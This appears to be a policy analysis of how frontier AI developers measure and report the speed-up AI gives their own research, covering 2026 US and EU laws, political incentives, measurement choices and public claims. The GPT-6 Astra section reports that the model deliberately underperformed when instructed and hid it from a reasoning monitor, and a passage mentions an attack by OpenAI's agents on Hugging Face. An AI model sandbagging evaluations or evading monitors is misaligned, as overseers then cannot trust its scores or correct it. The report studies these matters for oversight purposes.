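AGORA's archived copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual computer calculations). A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send state officials a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

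New York and Illinois adopted the same two triggers. New York replaced the original text of its RAISE Act with a version that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law also takes effect in January 2027, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The details of the Illinois law here come from the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

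California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, imposes no duties on developers. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving outside auditors, but developers do not have to use one.

The EU AI Act has a lower computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. An official code of practice describes how.

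| Law | Status in December 2026 | What triggers duties | Duties for models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, regular risk summaries, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Enforced from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, with frameworks and yearly audits from 2028 |
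| California SB 813 | Enacted | Nothing | None |
| EU AI Act and code | In force for general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations | Probably a framework and incident reports |

Computing power fits California's criteria for a legal trigger better than a research speed-up does. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, considering whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify this. A count of operations meets both criteria reasonably well. A speed-up would meet them poorly, because a developer can measure it only after its researchers have used the model for a while, and outsiders would have to rely on the developer's figure.

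### Risk findings

A high speed-up could still lead to legal duties if the developer treated it as a sign of risk. The three state laws on frontier developers define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A threefold research speed-up does not meet this definition. Research agents that nobody can supervise might, but the developer judges whether its speed-up is evidence that it has such agents.

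A high figure could also have legal consequences, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. Any promise in the framework about what the company will do at an AI research threshold may therefore become a legal obligation. But the company can argue that faster research is not a catastrophic risk, and keep the threshold in a separate voluntary policy. It can also raise the threshold, as Anthropic did in July, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

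### Models that never leave the company

A company may never release the models that speed up its research, so a law that applied only to released models would not cover them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how US and EU rules treat such models. California and New York require public transparency reports only when a developer releases a model, but their rules on frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports also cover internal use.

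The state laws also call for developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither California nor New York defines that word. A company that reported AI doing most of its research would struggle to deny extensive use. This gives developers a legal reason to report low automation figures, but a weak one, because Anthropic and OpenAI already say publicly that they use their models heavily.

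Reporting a high figure in a risk summary would probably do a developer less political harm than publishing it. The summaries are confidential, and the public cannot obtain them under open-records laws, although New York officials may pass them to other parts of government. A developer could therefore give officials a high figure and voters a low one. Officials who noticed the gap might ask about it, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive only the summaries, without the test data, and cannot check them independently.

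Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers internal use too. On their interpretation, a company that builds a model into a system for its own use has placed the model on the market, and the exemption for scientific research should not apply if the company is speeding up work on its commercial models. But they conclude that EU regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures, because a detailed report on a model is due only when the company places it on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, since a model that counts as on the market should need the detailed report.

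The EU code comes closest to making a speed-up legally relevant. A company must update its assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, and the company judges what is material. It would struggle to call a change immaterial if it had just announced that the new model had tripled the pace of its research, but could do so more easily if it had announced a modest speed-up.

### The politics of research automation in late 2026

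In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, summarises the letter's case as three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks.

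IFP finds empirical support for the first claim, but says the letter lacks specific justification for any of the three. It is also unclear whether automation has already accelerated AI progress. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest its Mythos models set a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slower pace in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to IFP, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development.

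In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Later that month, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

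The administration has nevertheless put some pressure on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes one bill, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

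In September, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Hawley was responding to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, not to anything OpenAI had reported about the speed of its research.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a joint committee specifically because of the danger of automated AI research.

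Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. Another pair of bills, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. These also use computing power as the trigger. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that they would pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running, with up to 20 years in prison for violations.

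A new law would still have to survive a presidential veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stronger rules, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. He expects it to be hard to win that many without weakening the rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

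### A high figure as a reason for new rules

There are two opposed views of how these politics affect a developer's report. The first is that a high speed-up figure hurts the developer by making new rules more likely. The public is receptive to such evidence. Wiblin cites polling in which 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Automated research is also now a political issue in its own right, so the proposed committee would probably call a company that announced a threefold speed-up as its first witness.

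However, any one figure probably has little effect. Politicians who want to regulate AI can already cite cyberattacks by AI agents. Voters passed dozens of local measures against data centres in November, but Landes attributes these mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and halving a reported speed-up would not address those complaints. In the earlier notation, C could be very large, because a federal regulator might block a model worth billions of dollars, but Δp, how much reporting a lower figure would reduce the chance of this, is probably a percentage point or two at most.

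Some politicians may also welcome high figures. AP reports that Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and the stock market, so a rapid speed-up at a US company could strengthen his case for leaving the industry alone. A developer might therefore have worried less about a high figure in 2026 than it will once Democrats chair the committees.

If this view is right, the developers with the most to lose from rules should understate acceleration the most. A limit on the pace of research would restrain the fastest company most, so that company has a stronger reason to understate than one two years behind, which might exaggerate to attract investors. Whether a developer's leaders say they support regulation should make little difference.

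### A high figure as support for a developer's own case

On the opposing view, some developers want the government to act, and a high figure helps them persuade it. A developer that wants a coordinated slowdown, for example, gains from reporting fast research, as steelmakers seeking tariffs gained from reporting low profits. The sign of c reverses for such developers, as it does for banks.

OpenAI's chief scientist made such a case in September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He asked for widely mandated safety bars, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until such standards exist. His argument would be weaker if OpenAI reported that AI had barely changed the pace of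 its research.

But OpenAI also reported less impressive results. Fortune (2026) covered the essay together with the company's announcement about automating its research. More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over. A company that wanted only to alarm legislators would have had little reason to publish these results, but they might reassure readers who worried that OpenAI was losing control of its research.

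A developer may publicly support regulation without wanting it, because it risks little by asking for rules that the president is likely to veto. High figures may also appeal to investors, especially since Pachocki's essay describes self-improvement as the only way for OpenAI to remain at the frontier. The call for a slowdown could be sincere even if the high figure is partly meant to attract investors.

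If some developers want rules, understatement should be most common among those that oppose them. Developers that ask for a slowdown should report their speed-up accurately or exaggerate it. Their employees would also make understatement difficult, because anyone who signed a letter stating that companies are close to automating AI research would notice if their employer reported that AI had made little difference.

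### Rules for everyone and penalties for one company

A developer can want rules that bind every company and still fear an inquiry or a blocked release that affects only itself. Let q be the rise in the chance of a general rule when the developer reports a high figure, and W the value of that rule to the developer, which is negative if it would lose by it. Let s be the rise in the chance of action against that developer alone, and F the cost of that action. The political effect of the high figure is

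qW − sF

Suppose a developer would gain $1.5 billion from a general rule because it could spend less on racing its competitors. Reporting a high figure raises the chance of the rule by 4 percentage points, an expected gain of $60 million. It also raises the chance of a $2 billion delay to the developer's next model by 2 points, an expected cost of $40 million, so the developer gains $20 million overall. If a likely veto cuts the first effect to 1 point, the expected gain from the rule falls to $15 million and the developer loses $25 million overall. A competitor that faces the same risk of delay but would lose $1.5 billion from the rule is $100 million worse off reporting a high figure in the first case and $55 million worse off in the second.

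When a new law is unlikely but inquiries are common, even a developer that sincerely wants regulation may have a political reason to understate its AI research acceleration. This roughly describes Washington at the end of 2026, although state legislatures and the SI Force could change it. If federal rules become more likely, supporters of regulation should have a reason to overstate instead, and opponents should have a stronger reason to understate. A test should compare developers' reports as a bill becomes more or less likely to pass, and classify each developer as a supporter or opponent before looking at its figures.

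A supporter's incentive could reverse again once it gets the rule. A high figure helps to persuade Congress to create a regulator, but the regulator could then use the same figure to block the company's next model. IFP has proposed thresholds for risky kinds of automated research, with incentives for companies that exceed them to move resources elsewhere. If such thresholds became law, a high figure could have direct consequences even for a developer that had asked for them. The developer might then change the direction of its reporting, as did the companies whose reported profits rose once they had won trade protection and had to renew it. It might report a higher speed-up in an essay asking Congress to act than in a later application to release a model.

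## How measurement choices can lower the reported figure

A developer can give legislators a high speed-up figure and regulators a lower one without lying to either, because honest methods can give very different results for the same company. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After eleven weeks of work with the company's data, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

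A developer has to make at least seven choices before it has a figure to publish.

| Choice | Option that tends to lower the figure | Option that tends to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Speed of progress across the company | Output of each researcher |
| Baseline | Last year, when AI already helped | No AI at all |
| Tasks counted | Coding alone, with other work assumed unchanged | Every task that AI helps with |
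| Attribution | Credit to whoever had the idea | Credit to AI for the time it saved |
| Testing | One attempt with basic tools | Many attempts with the best tools |
| Timing | Released models only | The newest internal models |
| Respondents | Staff who have barely used the model | Staff who use it all day |

The option that gives the lower figure is sometimes the better measure. For example, the speed of the whole company is a better guide to how fast AI is advancing than the output of each researcher. But small reductions add up. If each of the seven choices lowered the figure by 10 per cent and the effects multiplied, a developer whose research ran three times as fast would report that it ran 1.4 times as fast.

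### Fast coding and slower research

Amdahl's law shows how much of a gain in coding can disappear over the whole research cycle. Suppose AI makes a fraction f of the cycle s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole cycle then runs faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 30 per cent of the research cycle and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37. Instant coding would raise this only to 1.43. For a tenfold coding speed-up to double the speed of the whole cycle, coding would have to take about 56 per cent of it. AI can therefore write most of a company's code while the research speed-up stays well below 2.

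Anthropic's staff and METR could both be right, because a large gain in human work can produce a much smaller gain in the whole research cycle. If human work took half of the cycle and waiting for computers took the other half, making the human work 12 times faster would make the whole cycle 1.85 times faster. METR gave the staff estimates little weight anyway. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they came from informal Slack polls, which people answered with little effort.

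A developer that publishes 1.37 has assumed that AI helps only with coding. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and they describe ways in which AI could help at every stage. Suppose that, besides coding:

- analysis takes 20 per cent of the cycle, and AI makes it three times faster
- monitoring experiments takes 10 per cent, and AI makes it twice as fast
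- choosing ideas takes 10 per cent, and AI makes it 1.2 times faster
- waiting for results takes 30 per cent, and AI does not change it

The whole cycle then runs 1.89 times faster, or 2.33 times faster if better-chosen experiments also cut the waiting by a third. Most benchmarks test software engineering, so developers have the least data on the other stages, and the figure depends heavily on those stages. A developer can say in good faith that it counted only the gains it had measured.

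The reported speed-up also depends on when the developer measures how long each stage takes. Suppose coding took 30 per cent of the cycle before AI made it ten times faster. It now takes 0.03 of a cycle that has shrunk to 0.73, or about 4 per cent. An analyst working from current time records could easily make the mistake of putting that 4 per cent into the formula, which gives a speed-up of 1.04. The correct figure is 1.37, because without AI coding would take ten times as long and the cycle would grow from 0.73 back to 1.

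Researchers also write more code when AI makes it faster to write. Suppose they now write three times as much. Their old mix of work would take 1.37 times as long without AI, but their new mix would take 1.6/0.79, or 2.03 times as long. The first figure ignores the value of the extra code, while the second overvalues it, because researchers would not have written that code if it had taken as long as before. A fair figure probably lies in between, and a developer can defend reporting either 1.37 or 2.03.

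### Testing for a doubling

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled. The company measures that pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

To test for a doubling, Anthropic plots its models' scores against time and picks a date when the trend may have changed. It fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A result of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before. The company must still decide whether AI caused the change and whether the change will last.

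The result can depend heavily on the date chosen for the break in the trend. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the company's estimates ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The highest estimate put the break at Claude Opus 4.6, only two months earlier, and the index then rose at 67.4 points a year instead of 15.7. When a line is fitted to so few models, an error in one score can change its slope a lot. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, points out that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

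Waiting for more models makes the result more reliable but delays it. Suppose the index normally rises 16 points a year, and any score could be 2 points too high or too low. Two months after the pace doubles, a new model would be only 2.7 points above the old trend, which measurement error could explain. After six months it would be 8 points above. Requiring a doubling to be sustained is therefore sensible, but it also gives a developer a respectable reason to wait.

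The test is also backward-looking because a model's score reflects the tools researchers had while building it. The test cannot measure how much the new model will speed up their work. If each model helps more than the one before, the published figure will be lower than the current speed-up.

METR ran a version of this test during its assessment. It found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Researchers were already using AI tools in the earlier period, so the ratio leaves out whatever help they had then. If AI was already making research 10 per cent faster, the speed-up over research with no AI would be about 2.1. But Infobae reports that METR also thought the earlier growth might have been unusually slow, which would make 1.9 too high.

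Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its other figures match those in larger outlets. If the range is right, a developer that wanted to report almost no acceleration could have done so with a defensible method.

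Leaving out unreleased models lowers the figure too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more. Anthropic could have used its latest internal models in both cards, but publishing their scores would also have shown competitors how good they were.

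Wording also matters when the figure is close to 2. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

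The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold, or how unsure the company was of it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

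### Who gets the credit

A developer can report a doubling and still say that AI did not cause it. Anthropic's estimates for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, so most were probably above 2, but the company attributed the faster progress to advances by its human researchers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If progress ran 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a 1.72-times speed-up. A developer that credited AI with half of the acceleration would report 1.45.

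Deciding what share of progress to credit to AI is hard because people and AI work on the same discoveries. Suppose a researcher has an idea that would have taken six months to test and refine without AI, but takes two months with it. A developer could truthfully list the result as a human advance because the idea was the researcher's. But the company has it four months earlier because of AI, and a measure of speed should count those four months.

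Staff told METR that Anthropic's research advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant, with little fully autonomous work. A developer in that position that credited AI only with discoveries it made alone would attribute almost none of the acceleration to AI, even if its researchers were working twice as fast.

### Counting automated tasks

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a different kind of figure, the R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of research that AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a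 separate Claude model then rated them on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

Anthropic could truthfully have said, based on the August ratings described earlier, that AI did none of its research unaided, that AI led about a quarter of it, or that AI collaborated on or led nearly all of it. Anthropic published all three figures, so readers can see the range, but a developer that published only the first would have left a very different impression.

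The middle figure also depends on how strictly the judge separates levels 3 and 4. If a stricter judge had moved a third of the level 4 work down to level 3, the headline figure would have been about 17 per cent instead of 26. Using Claude as the judge makes it easy to repeat the measurement with the same instructions, but the company trained the model that grades its work. Claude might rate AI's contribution too high or too low, which researchers could check by rating a sample of the tasks themselves.

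The developer must also decide how much each task counts. Suppose a team has 80 tasks that take an hour each and 20 that take ten hours each, and AI leads 40 of the short ones and two of the long ones. AI then leads 42 per cent of the tasks but 21 per cent of the hours. Counting hours makes sense if the question is how much human work AI replaces, but it gives a lower figure than counting each task equally if AI mostly leads short tasks.

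The list of tasks can also go out of date. As AI takes over tasks, researchers move to work it cannot yet do, such as checking what the agents have produced. Suppose AI leads 60 of the 100 tasks on last year's list, and researchers have since added 50 new ones that they do themselves. AI's share is 60 per cent on the old list and 40 per cent on the updated one. The updated list describes the company's present work more accurately, but if the company keeps adding new tasks, the share could stay flat for years while AI took over everything that researchers used to do.

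Anthropic's index also relies on what people wrote down. The records may omit work that an agent did overnight and no one mentioned, which would lower AI's reported share. They may also omit decisions that researchers made over lunch, which would raise it.

### How hard to push the model

A developer can also make a model look less capable by putting little effort into elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. This work includes writing good instructions, giving the model useful tools, and allowing it enough time and attempts.

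The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. Suppose a model completes a research task 30 per cent of the time, and researchers can easily tell when it has succeeded. If they let it try five times and each attempt is independent, it succeeds at least once in 83 per cent of cases (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). A developer could report either figure and describe its method accurately.

The higher figure is usually closer to how companies use their own models. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A company that can run that many agents can repeat a task or give the same problem to several of them. Extra attempts help less when results are hard to check, because someone has to work out which answer is right.

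Testing more carefully does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic says public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sought that evidence from its staff.

### Sixteen people and one question

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff described earlier. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how the design of such a survey can make a model look less capable even if everyone answers honestly.

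The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1 per cent. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter their own percentage.

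Five of the 16 first chose a different answer. Anthropic sent those five direct messages and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on these staff, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

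Following up only the high answers can lower the result even without any pressure. Suppose three of the five people who gave high answers misunderstood the question, as did three of the 11 who gave low answers. Correcting all six mistakes would still leave five high answers, but correcting only the three high ones would leave two.

One of the five participants never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR left the objection out of an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it recommends that readers use the original.

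The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Its title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the stricter safety level at stake, and its first line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor problem, but it matters more for the political cost hypothesis because respondents knew which answers could bring new obligations for their employer.

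Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had clearly said no, as many as 17 per cent of its research staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Anthropic did not say how long each of them had used the model, and METR was especially sceptical that people could judge what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

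METR also raised an objection that a better survey would not have resolved. If AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the direction of research, it would not have fully automated research, but progress might be much faster. Respondents asked whether AI could replace researchers could therefore correctly answer no when the speed-up was already large.

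METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Its own evaluations of the model persuaded it, as did the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

The missing answer is a small understatement under the definition used here, because Anthropic reported a slightly weaker finding than its survey supported. The report also left out the word "modest" when describing the tool improvements the survey had asked about, which made the result sound a little more reassuring. Both errors made the model look less capable, but two errors are too few to show a motive, and Anthropic gave METR the information that exposed them.

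### Developers who overestimate their gains

Surveys can also produce figures that are too high. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took them 19 per cent longer with AI.

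In the trial, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, while the developer believed that it had taken about 80. Developers therefore overestimated their speed with AI by about 50%. If the Anthropic staff who estimated a fourfold gain in March 2026 had overestimated by the same proportion, their real gain would have been about 2.7-fold. They were a different group with much better tools, so their error could have been larger or smaller. But the trial is an honest reason for an AI company to report a smaller gain than its staff claim, and METR cited its experience with such trials when it criticised the Opus 4.6 survey.

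By the time of METR's later follow-up study, many developers did not want to work without AI, and they kept some tasks out of the study in case METR told them to do them without it. In early 2026 METR said this made its new estimates unreliable and probably too low, and that AI was likely helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI makes six of them 1.1 times faster and the other four five times faster, for an overall speed-up of 1.6. If the developer keeps those four out of a randomized trial because they might have to do them without AI, the trial will measure a speed-up of 1.1. An AI company could run the same kind of trial on its own researchers, publish the result and describe the method accurately.

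## What developers say in public about AI in their own research

Developers could use these methods to make AI look like a minor help in their research, but in public they mostly present it as a major one. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all volunteered large figures for how much of their work AI does. A company that feared a windfall tax would be unlikely to advertise record profits, so these figures are the best evidence that AI developers do not generally understate AI's role in their research.

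### The share of code that AI writes

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share well above 30 per cent. These figures cover all of Google, including products such as Search and Android, so they are weak evidence about AI research. Pichai gave them on earnings calls, where a high share suggested to investors that Google's AI worked and made its engineers more productive.

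Anthropic's share of more than 80 per cent is more relevant, because the company does little except build and sell AI models. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic thinks 80 per cent is a cautious figure, partly because ordinary software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. If Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, ordinary software generated 10 and people typed 8, Claude's share would be 82 per cent of all lines but 91 per cent of those written by Claude or a person.

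### Anthropic's account of June 2026

Anthropic published its code share in *When AI builds itself*, along with several results that a company trying to look harmless would have withheld. It gives each new model the same test of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs would not speed up as much.

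In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

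Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next in research. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. Five months earlier, the figure for the best model was 51 per cent. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

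A company trying only to impress investors could have left out that last result. Anthropic put it in a footnote, where it is less prominent than the 64 per cent but still lets a careful reader see that Claude's judgement was much weaker than the headline implied.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced the company's "automated research intern" on 6 September. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an AI agent running) for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000.

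OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. One of the main internal channels where researchers ask colleagues for technical help had become quieter. Fewer people were coming to several support teams' office hours, and one team had stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements.

OpenAI notes in the post that its supply of computing power also grew, which may explain some of the extra experiments. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its measures of activity, because the work that agents cannot do will become the bottleneck. Its agents also still needed a lot of human help, as described earlier.

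The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays counts the time that agents spend running, including time spent on work that fails. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it is easy to misread as three extra researchers for every human one. The investor Tunguz compares the figure to paying for a second and third shift, and doubts that those shifts produce as much as the first.

Gear Live (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. The definition is also modest, since it requires only that agents can do well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI was therefore very unlikely to fail its own assessment, so the announcement is weaker evidence than the figures that came with it.

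### Formal findings from the same weeks

Three days before that post, OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model's ability to improve AI systems below the High threshold, which requires a model to help researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI tested Astra on five kinds of research work, including speeding up code for the company's own chips and training small models. In the most realistic test, Astra had to diagnose 41 problems from OpenAI's own experiments, most of them bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 32 out of 41 (78 per cent), better than its predecessor but below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

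The test has only 41 problems, so that score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. OpenAI also calls its test results a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or longer runs could improve the results.

Astra could also score badly on purpose. When OpenAI told it to do this on a software engineering test and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught none of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this unprompted. If a score were too low for this reason, the developer would not be understating the result, because it would be reporting what it saw.

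Anthropic's formal findings were similarly cautious. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) found that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. In July, it found the same for Claude Opus 5, which it judged "not close to substituting" for its research staff. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published within days of the company's September index, put the speed-up in AI progress at 1.5 times or more.

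| Public claim | Date | Audience | Formal finding | Date | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude writes more than 80% of merged code, and staff estimate a fourfold gain in output | June 2026 | Public and policymakers | Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 do not cross the AI research threshold | 30 June and 24 July 2026 | Customers, regulators and safety researchers |
| OpenAI: it has an automated research intern, and agents work 3.1 days for each human day | 6 September 2026 | Public and policymakers | GPT-6 Astra is below High for AI self-improvement | 3 September 2026 | Customers, regulators and safety researchers |
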